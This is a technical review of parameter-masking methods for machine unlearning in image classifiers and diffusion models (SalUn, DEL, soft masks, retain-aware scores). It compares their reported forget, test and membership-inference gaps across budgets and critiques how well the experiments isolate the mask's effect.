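A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, over as many as a thousand steps. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, guided by a label or a text prompt. To make such a model forget airplanes, SalUn trains it to make the same prediction for the label "airplane" as it would for some other class:

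(prediction for "airplane" − prediction for another class)² + β × ordinary loss on the retain set

Here β sets the weight of the retained images. The mask comes from the model's ordinary training loss on the forget set, and the budget is 50%.

On a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, SalUn's image quality was close to that of retraining. Fan and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. SalUn scored 11.21, the retrained model 11.69, and a rival method called Erased Stable Diffusion 17.37. All three removed the forgotten class completely according to a separate classifier, although Fan and colleagues write in the paper's text that SalUn was 0.84 points behind Erased Stable Diffusion.

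SalUn was also tested on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, where it removed each of ten object classes in turn, such as churches and golf balls. On average, 99.82% of SalUn's images for the forgotten prompts no longer showed the object, compared with 99.40% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. SalUn also had the lowest average FID of the three methods, at 1.22. In a test on nudity, the model was trained to treat "a photo of a nude person" like "a photo of a person wearing clothes". Given prompts known to elicit nude images, it produced fewer of them than models trained with either of the other two methods.

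These are good results for SalUn as a complete method, but they don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the methods it was compared with use different losses. The paper's evidence on the choice of weights is sample pictures from the CIFAR-10 generator. With a random mask, requests for airplanes produced noise, and several pictures of other classes got worse. SalUn's mask avoided both problems. This suggests that the choice of weights can matter even at a 50% budget, but a handful of pictures without scores is weak evidence, and one learning rate may not suit both masks.

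### A 5% budget for one-step generators

Newer image generators turn noise into a picture in a single pass through the network. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, adapted SalUn to two of these generators as a baseline for their method. They report that image quality collapsed when 50% of the weights could change, so they let only the 5% with the largest gradients change.

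A single-pass generator may tolerate fewer changes because it has no later steps to correct an error. A multi-step model makes many small corrections, each starting from the previous step's image, so later steps can remove some of a small error introduced by a changed weight. In a single-pass model, that error goes straight into the finished image. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation, however, and errors can also build up over many steps.

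The loss may also be a cause. The CIFAR-10 generators in this experiment take no class label, so the adapted method first uses a classifier to find the noise inputs that produce the class to be forgotten, such as ships. It then trains the generator to turn those inputs into pure noise, whereas the original SalUn steers requests for the forgotten class towards another class. Training a network to output noise for some inputs, without a label to separate them from the rest, could easily damage its other pictures.

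Even at 5%, SalUn damaged image quality considerably. The FID for the remaining classes rose from 4.64 to 42.02 on one generator and from 8.01 to 32.72 on the other. Averaged over three forgotten classes, SalUn reduced the number of forgotten-class images by 60.82% and 75.83%, respectively. The baseline Selective Amnesia used the same loss but penalised changes to important weights instead of freezing any. It removed more of the forgotten class (72.50% and 80.51%) but damaged image quality more, with FIDs of 51.61 and 41.51.

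The 5% figure is a setting for a baseline, not a measured optimum. Choi and colleagues report no scores for the 50% runs and no series of budgets between 5% and 50%. Still, their experience shows that SalUn's usual 50% can be a poor default for another kind of model.

### Soft masks

All of these masks either freeze a weight or free it completely. A soft mask scales each weight's update by a number between 0 and 1. Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, compute that number from the weight's gradient g:

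scale = |2 × (σ(g) − 0.5)|, where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gradient of 2 gives a scale of 0.76, a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.05, and a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.005. For small gradients the scale is about half the gradient's size, so the soft mask also shrinks the whole update when most gradients are small.

Tran and Le used the soft mask in an algorithm that first pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every class on the forget set, then separates the forgotten images from the retained ones in the network's internal representation. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% forget set, the average gap was 1.60 without a mask, 1.55 with an ordinary mask and 1.54 with the soft mask, which is practically a tie. With a 50% forget set, the gaps were 1.85, 1.93 and 1.54, in the same order. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ordinary mask did worse than no mask at both forget-set sizes, and the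 soft mask did best. At 50%, the gaps were 4.64, 5.17 and 3.44. Tran and Le don't report how much these figures varied between runs, and a smaller learning rate without any mask might have produced some of the same benefit.

Fan and colleagues had less success with a soft version of SalUn, which lets every weight change but adds a penalty proportional to the total distance the weights have moved. After each training step, the algorithm pulls each weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, or all the way back if it has moved less than that. The average gap was 2.19 with a 10% forget set and 4.30 with a 50% one, compared with 1.15 and 2.65 for the ordinary mask.

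Soft masks make the parameter budget harder to define. In the penalised version of SalUn, training determines how many weights change, rather than a preset limit. In WSS-CL, every weight with a nonzero gradient on the forget set can change, so the budget is formally close to 100%, even if most of the change occurs in a small share of the weights. Counting only weights with a scale above a cutoff of, say, 0.1 would give a smaller figure, but a cutoff of 0.01 could give a very different one.

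## Choosing by layer, channel or single weight, compared at many budgets

SalUn ranks single weights, and the ones it frees can lie anywhere in the network. A mask can also free whole layers or channels. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared four rules of these kinds, with budgets from a small share of the weights to nearly all of them. They tuned the training settings separately for each rule and budget, so poorly chosen step sizes are much less of a concern than in other comparisons. They originally claimed a new state of the art, but in the abstract of the 2025 journal version they claim better trade-offs between forgetting and accuracy. The numbers below come from the original version, released in December 2024.

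They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then removed half the bird images and half the dog images, 5,000 in all, or a tenth of the training data. A model retrained without these images still learns both classes, but from half as many examples, so it recognises the forgotten birds and dogs less reliably than the original model does. Successful unlearning has to reduce accuracy on those images by the same amount.

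The unlearning algorithm was "reset and fine-tune". It also trained the final classification layer in every run, regardless of the mask, but that layer has only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights.

### Where a network keeps what it has memorized

Two of the rules come from research on memorization. A network memorizes an example, in the sense used there, if it gets the label right only because the example was in its training data. The score for one example is

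P(right label, trained with the example) − P(right label, trained without it)

where "right" means matching the label in the data, so a mislabelled cat scores close to 1 and a typical cat close to 0. For a forget set of one image, the score is the amount by which unlearning should lower forget accuracy. If researchers knew which weights hold memorized labels, those weights would be obvious candidates for the mask.

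One proposal is that memorisation happens near the output. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took an image's internal representation after each layer, found the 30 training images with the most similar representations, and predicted the image's class by a vote among their labels. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later vote agrees with the network's final answer. Typical images had small depths, while mislabelled or confusing ones often had depths in the last layers. Baldock and colleagues concluded that early layers generalise while later layers memorise. But a vote only shows where the answer becomes readable, and the weights that made it readable could be in earlier layers.

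In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly. They trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all of the wrong labels it had memorized. Since the retraining left out the mislabelled images, the frozen layers must have held the information.

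This test can only show that a layer is unnecessary. Maini and colleagues count a layer as unnecessary if the memorized labels come back at any point during the retraining, and in some runs the labels disappeared again. In a network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% with one layer and ended below 10%. The low final accuracy does not prove that the layer held the memory, because training may have found another solution.

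They then looked for smaller units, removing one channel at a time from a ResNet-9 until its answer for a chosen image changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. In both groups, the channels were scattered over many layers to a similar degree. Removing the channels behind a mislabelled image also did less harm to the rest of the training set than removing those behind a correctly labelled one. This suggests that a good mask for memorized examples would select a few channels spread across many layers.

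### The four rules

The deepest-layers rule frees the k layers closest to the output. Combined with resetting, it is the same as EU-k, a baseline from *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) that retrains the last k layers from scratch on the retain set. The shallowest-layers rule frees the k layers closest to the input, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues included it as a control. Neither rule uses the forget set, and a larger k means a larger budget.

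The critical-channels rule adapts the search by Maini and colleagues. For each forgotten image, it resets the channel with the highest score, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the network misclassifies the image. The mask frees every channel that was reset for at least one image. The original search looked for channels that raise the loss on the chosen image while keeping the average loss on other training data low. As Torkzadehmahani and colleagues describe their version, the score uses only the chosen image, so the rule can pick channels that the network needs for every image.

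The search is also slow. If each of the 5,000 images took about 16 steps, as the correctly labelled ones did in the ResNet-9, it would need about 80,000 gradient computations. Gradient ranking, the fourth rule, is SalUn's selection with an adjustable threshold, and needs one pass over the forget set in batches.

### What happened as the budget shrank

At budgets close to 100%, the deepest-layers rule matched the retrained model on every measure, as expected when nearly all the weights are reset. As the budget shrank, its test accuracy held up, but it soon stopped forgetting, leaving forget accuracy far above the target.

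This is unsurprising given the retraining experiment by Maini and colleagues. The frozen early layers were trained on the forgotten birds, so they probably still turn those photographs into representations that resemble those of other birds. A new last layer can learn to classify such representations from the retained birds, and then classifies the forgotten ones correctly too.

The shallowest-layers rule, by contrast, forgot well at much smaller budgets, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for that reason. But its test accuracy was poor at several of those budgets. They suspect that resetting early layers disrupts the flow of information through the network more than resetting later ones does.

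At budgets of 14% and 25%, the network still classified at least 99.98% of the retain set correctly, but it had relearned those images in a way that worked less well on new ones. A plausible reason is that the frozen later layers had adapted to the old early layers, so the new early layers had to produce similar outputs. This would also explain why the problem goes away at 100%, where nothing is frozen.

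Gradient ranking forgot about as well as the shallowest-layers rule and kept more test accuracy, though Torkzadehmahani and colleagues call the improvement small. Its size varied a lot in their other experiments with reset and fine-tune. These are the gaps at a budget of 30% for a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches) on SVHN and a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection:

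| Network | Forget set | Shallowest: forget gap | Shallowest: test gap | Gradient: forget gap | Gradient: test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Two classes | 5.20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.55 |
| Vision transformer | All classes | 3.09 | 3.56 | 0.78 | 3.68 |
| ResNet-50 | All classes | −1.69 | 11.72 | 1.36 | 6.09 |

On ImageNet, the shallowest-layers rule reduced test accuracy by almost twice as much as the other rule, but on SVHN, with a forget set from all classes, the two rules reduced it by the same amount.

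The search for the critical-channels rule ends early, so its results cover only small budgets, where it forgot too little. At a 16% budget, its forget gap was −13.25 and its test gap was 2.85, compared with −8.26 and 3.50 for gradient ranking. The five-point difference in forget gap is sizeable given uncertainties of about 1.5 and 0.9, although Torkzadehmahani and colleagues describe the two rules as performing similarly at the budgets where both have results.

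The budget alone can't explain this failure. With random labelling instead of resetting, the same rule at the same 16% had a forget gap of only −1.82. The mask therefore contained enough weights to bring forget accuracy down to about the right level, but resetting them did not do it. (Under the attack that uses the model's confidence, random labelling again left the forgotten images looking too unfamiliar, with a membership inference gap of −14.08.)

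I think the stopping rule is at fault here.

A misclassified image shows that the network relied on those channels for its answer, but other channels may still hold much of what it learned from the image, and fine-tuning can make that usable again. The rule may also be poorly suited to this forget set, because most of the evidence from Maini and colleagues concerns mislabelled images, while the forgotten birds and dogs had their ordinary labels.

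### A quarter of the weights can be one layer or thirteen

A ResNet-18 has far more weights near its output than near its input, which makes the comparison between deep and shallow layers less even than it looks. The last convolutional layer connects 512 channels to 512 others through filters of 3 × 3 weights, so it has

512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights

or 21% of the network. The first 13 of its 17 main convolutional layers have about 2.8 million between them, or 25%. At a budget of roughly a quarter, the shallowest-layers rule therefore replaces 13 layers and the deepest-layers rule replaces one, plus the small classification layer.

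So the curves don't show that early layers store more about the forgotten images than late ones do. Replacing 13 layers leaves few places for old information to remain, wherever it was stored. A vision transformer would be a fairer test because its blocks are all the same size, but Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report results for theirs only with the shallowest-layers rule.

At SalUn's usual settings, gradient ranking spreads its budget over early and late layers almost in proportion to their size. Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn's mask for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 places about 92% of its budget in the last two of the network's four stages and the classification layer. Those parts contain about 94% of the network's weights.

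### Single weights or whole channels

The critical-channels rule differs from gradient ranking in its slow image-by-image search, the unit it selects and the score it uses. To separate the effects of unit and score, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues left out the search and tested every combination of the two at a budget of 15%.

The critical-channels score for a weight is

score = |weight × gradient|

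Weight times gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. Setting a weight of 0.8 to zero moves it by −0.8, and if its gradient is 0.4, the loss changes by about −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. The gradient alone doesn't account for how far the weight will move. A reset replaces the weight with a small random value, which is close to deleting it, so weight times gradient looks like the better score for this algorithm.

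The rule scores each channel by averaging the highest few scores among its weights. It then frees whole channels, starting with the highest-scoring, until the next one would exceed the budget. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues expected channels to work better because any method of locating memorized data makes mistakes, and errors in the scores of individual weights have less effect on a decision about a whole channel.

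They also tried two scores that do not depend on the forget set in particular: the size of the weight alone, and weight times gradient with the gradient taken over all the training data. These are the gaps, for the forget set of birds and dogs and for one drawn from all ten classes:

| Unit | Score | Two classes: forget gap | Two classes: test gap | All classes: forget gap | All classes: test gap |
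|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Gradient | −7.58 | 3.63 | −6.72 | 1.98 |
| Single weight | Weight × gradient | 15.07 | 11.55 | 11.15 | 11.05 |
| Single weight | Weight size | 15.50 | 10.80 | 11.67 | 11.11 |
| Single weight | Weight × gradient, all training data | 14.03 | 10.60 | 11.19 | 10.90 |
| Channel | Gradient | −12.33 | 1.55 | −5.18 | 1.26 |
| Channel | Weight × gradient | 1.58 | 4.41 | 0.65 | 3.05 |
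| Channel | Weight size | 6.02 | 5.64 | 1.33 | 2.86 |
| Channel | Weight × gradient, all training data | −2.52 | 3.52 | 1.69 | 2.27 |

Neither change helps by itself. Selecting channels instead of single weights, still with the gradient score, makes the network forget even less. If single weights are scored by weight times gradient instead, forget accuracy falls 15 points below the target and test accuracy almost 12 points below. Together, the two changes bring forget accuracy within two points of the retrained model's, but they reduce test accuracy slightly more than gradient ranking did.

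The size of that success is uncertain. In a separate experiment at a 16% budget, the same combination had a forget gap of −2.86 and a test gap of 2.62. One extra percentage point of budget should not reduce forgetting by more than four points, so tuning or chance probably accounts for the difference. In both experiments, though, the combination came closer to the target forget accuracy than gradient ranking did.

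### Why the same score wrecks one mask and suits the other

With single weights, all three scores that include the size of the weight do nearly the same damage, even the one that ignores gradients altogether. The size of the weight must therefore be what matters. An invented network with two channels of three weights shows how this can happen:

| Channel | Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
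| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With a budget of three weights, ranking single weights by gradient frees those of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, so two of the three large weights stay frozen. Ranking them by weight times gradient frees all three large weights, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Both channels then lose the connections that contributed most to their output and keep only weak ones, which the mask freezes.

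Ranking channels by their average on the same score puts B (0.19) above A (0.11), so the mask frees every weight in B and none in A. Channel A works exactly as before, while channel B starts again and can learn a new feature from the retained images.

In a real network, a 15% mask of single weights can include weights from nearly every channel. If it includes most of the large weights, fine-tuning has to rebuild the network with 15% of its weights while the other 85% stay frozen at values that contribute little. The result should resemble a much smaller network trained from scratch, which would be worse on all images, forgotten or not. The results for the forget set drawn from all classes fit this well. Forget accuracy was 11.15 points below the retrained model's and test accuracy was 11.05 points below, so the low forget accuracy is part of general damage to the network.

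This explanation applies only when the selected weights are reset. Random labelling starts from their trained values and changes them gradually, so selecting many large weights need not destroy anything at the outset. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weight times gradient is a bad score for single weights in general.

### How much the forget set contributes

Rules for choosing channels did surprisingly well even when they didn't use the forget set. When the forgotten images came from all classes, choosing by weight size alone gave gaps of 1.33 and 2.86, close to the 0.65 and 3.05 from the score that used the forget set. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues find this reasonable, because a random sample of the training data should depend on much the same weights as the rest.

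For the birds and dogs, they conclude that using the forget set gives better unlearning. Weight size alone was clearly worse there. But taking the gradient over all the training data gave gaps of −2.52 and 3.52, while the tailored score's gaps went from 1.58 and 4.41 at 15% to −2.86 and 2.62 at 16%, so forget and test accuracy hardly distinguish the two. The membership inference gap favours the tailored score, at 3.33 against 6.73, so the benefit is modest.

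Using only the forget set also has a drawback when similar images remain in the retain set, as half the birds and dogs do here. To address this, Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues match each forgotten image with the retained image of the same class that has the most similar internal representation. Their selection rule then uses each weight's importance to both images.

Weight times gradient may do better partly because it selects more channels in early layers. Networks of this kind usually start training with larger weights in early layers, where each channel has fewer inputs. A typical channel has 576 inputs in the first stage of a ResNet-18 and 4,608 in the last, so the starting weights are about √8, or 2.8, times larger in the first stage. If some of that difference survives training, multiplying by the weight favors early layers. In the layer experiments, resetting early layers produced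 more forgetting and lower test accuracy, and switching the channel score from gradient to weight times gradient had the same effects. A random mask that frees the same share of each layer as the weight-times-gradient mask can separate the benefit of choosing those layers from the benefit of choosing the right channels within them.

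## DEL: cutting the budget from 30% to 20%, and testing against random masks

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues select whole channels by weight times gradient, then apply reset and fine-tune. They call this method Deletion by Example Localization (DEL).

### How DEL fills the budget

A channel's score is the mean of its h highest weight scores, where h is a fixed number. DEL ranks the channels of all layers in a single list and frees them in order from the top until the next one would exceed the budget.

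Suppose h is 2 and a network has 20 weights, split between an early layer with four small channels and a late layer with three larger ones.

| Channel | Weight scores | Channel score | Weights used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Early 1 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Early 2 | 0.18, 0.12 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Late 2 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Early 3 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.07 | |
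| Late 3 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 | |
| Early 4 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.02 | |

A budget of 50% allows ten weights. The first three channels use eight, and Late 2 would bring the total to twelve, so the selection stops at eight, even though Early 3 would have fit exactly. In a ResNet-18 the unused budget is negligible, because the largest channels have 4,608 weights out of 11 million.

The mean over the top h scores is a compromise between summing and averaging over the whole channel. A sum would rank Late 2 (0.32) above Early 2 (0.30) only because Late 2 has more weights. A full mean would cut the score of Late 1 to 0.155 and rank it below Early 1, although Late 1 contains the most important weight in the network.

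The procedure does not set how much of each layer the mask frees. Here it frees half of the early layer and a third of the late one. In a ResNet-18, one channel in the last stage uses as much of the budget as eight in the first, so a mask can cover much of the early network while using little of the budget.

### From 30% to 20%

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested DEL's and SalUn's selection rules, each combined with random labelling, gradient difference, and reset and fine-tune, at budgets of 20% and 30%. The forget set was again half the birds and half the dogs in CIFAR-10.

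With 30% of the weights free, DEL's rule came very close to the retrained model on forget accuracy and membership inference. When the budget fell to 20%, forgetting weakened much more under SalUn's rule than under DEL's, and DEL's test accuracy was no worse. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without printed values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

This is the main evidence from classifiers that the choice of weights matters more at tight budgets. The same pattern appeared with three quite different algorithms, so it probably doesn't depend on a particular loss. The printed results at 16% also fit this pattern, since DEL came more than five points closer to the target forget accuracy than SalUn's rule did.

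But this result comes from one dataset, one network and one forget set, and two budgets are too few to tell whether SalUn's rule declines gradually or fails below some threshold. The comparison is also between two informed rules, so it shows only that one holds up better when the budget is cut. Showing that an informed choice gains more over chance as the budget shrinks would have required random masks at both budgets.

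Each experiment had only three runs, and DEL's forget gap had already shifted by more than four points between the separate experiments at 15% and 16%. Differences of that size between budgets may therefore also be due to chance, even where the reported 95% intervals are close to one point.

Step size is less of a concern. For random labelling on the birds and dogs, the best learning rate was 0.007 when every weight could change, 0.012 with SalUn's mask at 30%, and 0.02 with the critical-channels mask at 16%. Smaller masks mostly needed larger steps, as the first-order calculation predicts, although the best rate for the early-layer mask was still 0.007 at a 25% budget. The published search range for SalUn's mask ends at 0.01, below the reported best value of 0.012, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

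### What DEL achieved at 30%

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also tested DEL on SVHN with a vision transformer and on 100 classes of ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Each cell below gives the forget gap, then the test gap. Fine-tuning here means training every weight on the retain set without resetting any first.

| Data | Forget set | DEL | SalUn's rule | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two classes | 0.43 / 2.23 | −2.80 / 4.63 | −5.60 / −1.61 |
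| CIFAR-10 | All classes | 0.97 / 1.87 | −3.81 / 4.29 | −1.98 / −2.00 |
| SVHN | Two classes | 0.75 / 0.78 | 1.71 / 2.55 | −11.27 / −0.76 |
| SVHN | All classes | 0.46 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 3.68 | −2.73 / −0.91 |
| ImageNet | All classes | 0.78 / 5.20 | 1.36 / 6.09 | −6.96 / 0.54 |

DEL has the smallest forget gap in every row. The paper pairs each selection rule with the algorithm that suited it best, so on CIFAR-10 SalUn's rule is used with random labelling and DEL's with reset and fine-tuning. Those two rows therefore compare complete methods. On SVHN and ImageNet, both rules use reset and fine-tuning, so only the selection differs. DEL's advantage is clear on SVHN, mostly in test accuracy, but on ImageNet the intervals for the two rules overlap on both measures.

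The ImageNet results also show that using a mask can substantially reduce test accuracy. DEL's test accuracy was 5.20 points below the retrained model's, while fine-tuning lost only 0.54 points but left forget accuracy about seven points too high.

Even DEL's small forget gap there is partly misleading, because some of it comes from a general loss of accuracy. With a forget set drawn from all classes, general damage should lower forget and test accuracy by about the same amount. DEL's forget accuracy was only 0.78 points below the retrained model's, which is 4.4 points higher than its drop in test accuracy would predict. The same calculation gives 7.5 points for fine-tuning, so DEL did forget more, but only by about three points, less than the forget gaps suggest.

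On CIFAR-10 with a forget set from all classes, the subtraction gives 0.9 points for DEL, 8.1 for SalUn and almost exactly zero for plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had the best test accuracy, two points above the retrained model. This seems to weaken the case for masks, but the learning rate may help explain it. Fine-tuning worked best at a rate of 1.25, more than twelve times that of the original training, and steps that large probably overwrote much of what the network had stored. The retrained model was also a weak standard because it was trained for only 20 passes through the data, against 50 for the original.

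Fine-tuning had a membership inference gap of 6.24 under the attack that uses the model's confidence, which means that the model's confidence on the forgotten images still showed signs that it had trained on them. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report that DEL did clearly better than the other methods under this attack on CIFAR-10. On SVHN with a forget set from all classes, however, at least one method that changes every weight beat all the masked ones under both attacks.

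On the birds and dogs of CIFAR-10, all six methods without a mask forgot too little, with forget gaps from −1.50 to −5.60. Because they misread the sign of the gap, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues credit masks with avoiding overshoot, which cannot explain the advantage of masks here. Overshoot did happen elsewhere, for instance with random labelling on ImageNet, where forget accuracy fell 5.18 points too low.

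The −1.50 is from L1-sparse, which fine-tunes every weight while penalising the sum of their absolute values. Its test gap of 2.07 is practically the same as DEL's 2.23. DEL's advantage over the best method without a mask was therefore about one point of forget accuracy on this forget set.

### Random masks with the same layer shares

A selection rule can help by choosing the right layers, a suitable unit, or the right weights within each layer. To isolate the last effect, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues paired each mask with a random one that had the same unit and the same number of selections in each layer. In the 20-weight example, the random counterpart of DEL's mask would free two of the four early channels and one of the three late ones, chosen at random.

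They ran this control with reset and fine-tune on the birds and dogs, at a budget of 16%:

| Selection rule | Forget gap, real mask | Forget gap, random mask | Test gap, real mask | Test gap, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical channels | −13.25 | −18.60 | 2.85 | 1.99 |
| SalUn's rule | −8.26 | −13.26 | 3.50 | 1.91 |
| DEL | −2.86 | −8.58 | 2.62 | 1.89 |

Each real mask brought forget accuracy 5.0 to 5.7 points closer to the target than its random counterpart did. The 95% intervals extend 0.8 to 1.5 points on each side, so the effect is well supported for this setting. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that localized unlearning succeeds "beyond doubt" because it pinpoints critical parameters.

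The control also shows that DEL with a random mask forgot almost as much (−8.58) as SalUn with its real mask (−8.26), and lost much less test accuracy. Choosing channels at random, in the proportions that DEL assigns to each layer, therefore worked at least as well as choosing individual weights by their gradients.

SalUn's random mask and DEL's real one differ by 10.4 points. Switching to DEL's layer shares and to whole channels, while still choosing at random, accounts for 4.7 of those points and did not lower test accuracy (1.91 against 1.89). Choosing the right channels accounts for the other 5.7 but lowered test accuracy by 0.73 points.

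DEL's random mask copies both how DEL divides the budget among layers and its use of channels instead of single weights, so this control can't show which of the two produces the benefit. A random mask of single weights with the same division among layers would separate them. The division seems the more likely source, and the use of channels alone an unlikely one, because selecting channels by gradient at a 15% budget made the network forget less than selecting single weights by gradient did.

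All three real masks reduced test accuracy more than their random counterparts did. This is expected, because the rules are designed to select weights the network relies on, and it relies on many of those weights for retained images too. The larger drop also makes it unclear how much of the extra forgetting is specific to the photographs meant to be forgotten.

Birds and dogs make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images. If DEL's extra loss of 0.73 points fell entirely on those two classes, accuracy on unseen birds and dogs would drop by 3.65 points. Accuracy on the forgotten birds and dogs would presumably drop by about as much, because the network had become worse at both classes. Only about two of the 5.7 points would then come from forgetting the listed images. For SalUn's rule, the extra loss of 1.59 points could mean a drop of almost eight points on unseen birds and dogs, which is more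 than the five-point improvement in its forget gap.

These are extreme cases, since some of the damage must have reached other classes. Test accuracy on birds and dogs alone would show how much of it fell on those two classes, and any experiment that removes part of a class could easily report this kind of figure.

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also compared real and random masks at only one budget. They did not measure the difference at 30%. It could be smaller there, or it could be larger, because the advantage of an informed choice, measured in points, may peak at a medium budget.

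### When the mask has to fit the forget set

A real mask can beat a random one without being specific to the forget set, because it may just contain channels that matter for every image. The variants of DEL that score channels without singling out the forget set help test for this.

For a forget set drawn from all classes, tailoring hardly improved forget or test accuracy. The membership inference gaps at a 15% budget were also small: 0.69 with the gradient on the forget set, 1.67 with the gradient on all the training data, and −1.40 with the size of the weights alone. For the birds and dogs, tailoring helped, most clearly compared with using weight size alone.

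Even there, the gradient on all the training data gave a forget gap of only −2.52, while DEL's layer-matched random mask had a gap of −8.58 at nearly the same budget. The two numbers come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit over random selection comes from finding generally important channels.

If the people who ask for deletion are roughly a random sample of everyone in the training data, a developer could therefore compute one mask in advance and reuse it for each request. A request concentrated on a few classes would justify computing a new mask.

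### Sparing the retained images

Channels that matter for every image are also the ones whose loss does the most collateral damage. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed DEL's score so that it also takes the retain set into account. They compute weight times gradient once on the forget set and once on the retain set, then combine the two results in one of three ways:

- the difference, which is the forget score minus the retain score, or zero if that is negative;
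- the weighted difference, which first multiplies the forget score by 3, 5 or 7;
- the ratio, which is the forget score divided by the retain score.

Three invented weights show how differently these behave.

| Weight | Forget score | Retain score | Difference | Weighted by 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.620 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.340 | 6 |
| C | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0087 | 10 |

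DEL's original score ranks A first, although retained images depend on it nearly as much. The difference ranks B first. Multiplying the forget score by 3 puts A first again, and larger multiples bring the ranking even closer to the original. The ratio ranks C first, although C barely affects anything.

The remaining steps follow DEL. The method greedily selects parameters up to a 30% budget, resets them and fine-tunes on the retain set. The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a forget set of 5,000 from all classes. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues measured collateral damage on the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones. There were 4,575 of these neighbours, because some forgotten images shared one, and they were used only for evaluation. The retain scores were computed on either a random 5,000 retained images or all 35,000.

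| Score | Retained images used | Forget gap | Test gap | Gap on similar images | Membership inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set only (DEL) | None | 2.70 | 2.58 | 0.31 | 5.48 |
| Difference | 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4.98 |
| Difference | 35,000 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 4.16 |
| Weighted by 3 | 5,000 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 0.35 | 4.30 |
| Ratio | 5,000 | −3.86 | −1.16 | 0.02 | −0.34 |

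The difference score comes closest to the retrained model on forget and test accuracy together. As the example suggests, the weighted versions move back towards DEL, and the ratio score forgets too little.

The forget gap and test gap are nearly equal in the first four rows. Because the forget set is drawn from all classes, this means forgetting worked about equally well with all four masks, and DEL's forget accuracy was too low only because the whole network had become less accurate. The difference score's real gain is about two points of general accuracy. With the ratio score, however, the network remained 2.7 points more accurate on the forgotten images than its general accuracy would explain.

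The gap on similar images, which the new score was meant to improve, is tiny throughout. The retrained model classifies every retained image correctly, so a gap of 0.31 means about 14 mistakes among 4,575 images, and a gap of 0.04 means about two. Fine-tuning trains on these same images, so little damage remains afterwards. DEL's gap on the whole retain set was 0.49, so the model did better than average on the images most similar to the forgotten ones. The paper's text gives 0.49 as the gap on similar images, which makes the collateral damage look larger than it was. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that images with many close neighbours are easy to relearn, while damage is greater on rare ones.

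Their worry about averages is still reasonable. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare the predictions of unlearned and retrained models example by example and find that the discrepancies can be very unevenly distributed. The difference score shows signs of this too. With that score, test accuracy was only 0.64 points below the retrained model's overall, but 3.0 points below on deer and 2.2 points above on dogs. With 1,000 test images per class, some of that spread must be chance.

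### Is the difference score better than chance?

There is a more basic reason to doubt that the difference score finds weights specific to the forget set. In this experiment, the forget set and the 5,000 retained images are both random samples from the same training data, and the original model trained on both. Any difference between a weight's two scores therefore comes from which photographs happened to fall into which sample.

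Some of the difference between the two scores could reflect what the network memorised from those photographs. But scores made mostly of sampling noise would also give a positive difference for roughly half the weights. The experiment has no random mask to distinguish these explanations, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. A forget set drawn from two classes would have been a better test, because there would then be a reason to expect the scores to differ.

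The smaller sample also worked better than the full retain set, which is surprising if retain scores protect retained images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues think the full set contains unusual images that distort the scores. A simpler possibility is that gradients of opposite sign cancel more completely in an average over 35,000 images. The retain scores would then be smaller, and subtracting them would change DEL's ranking less.

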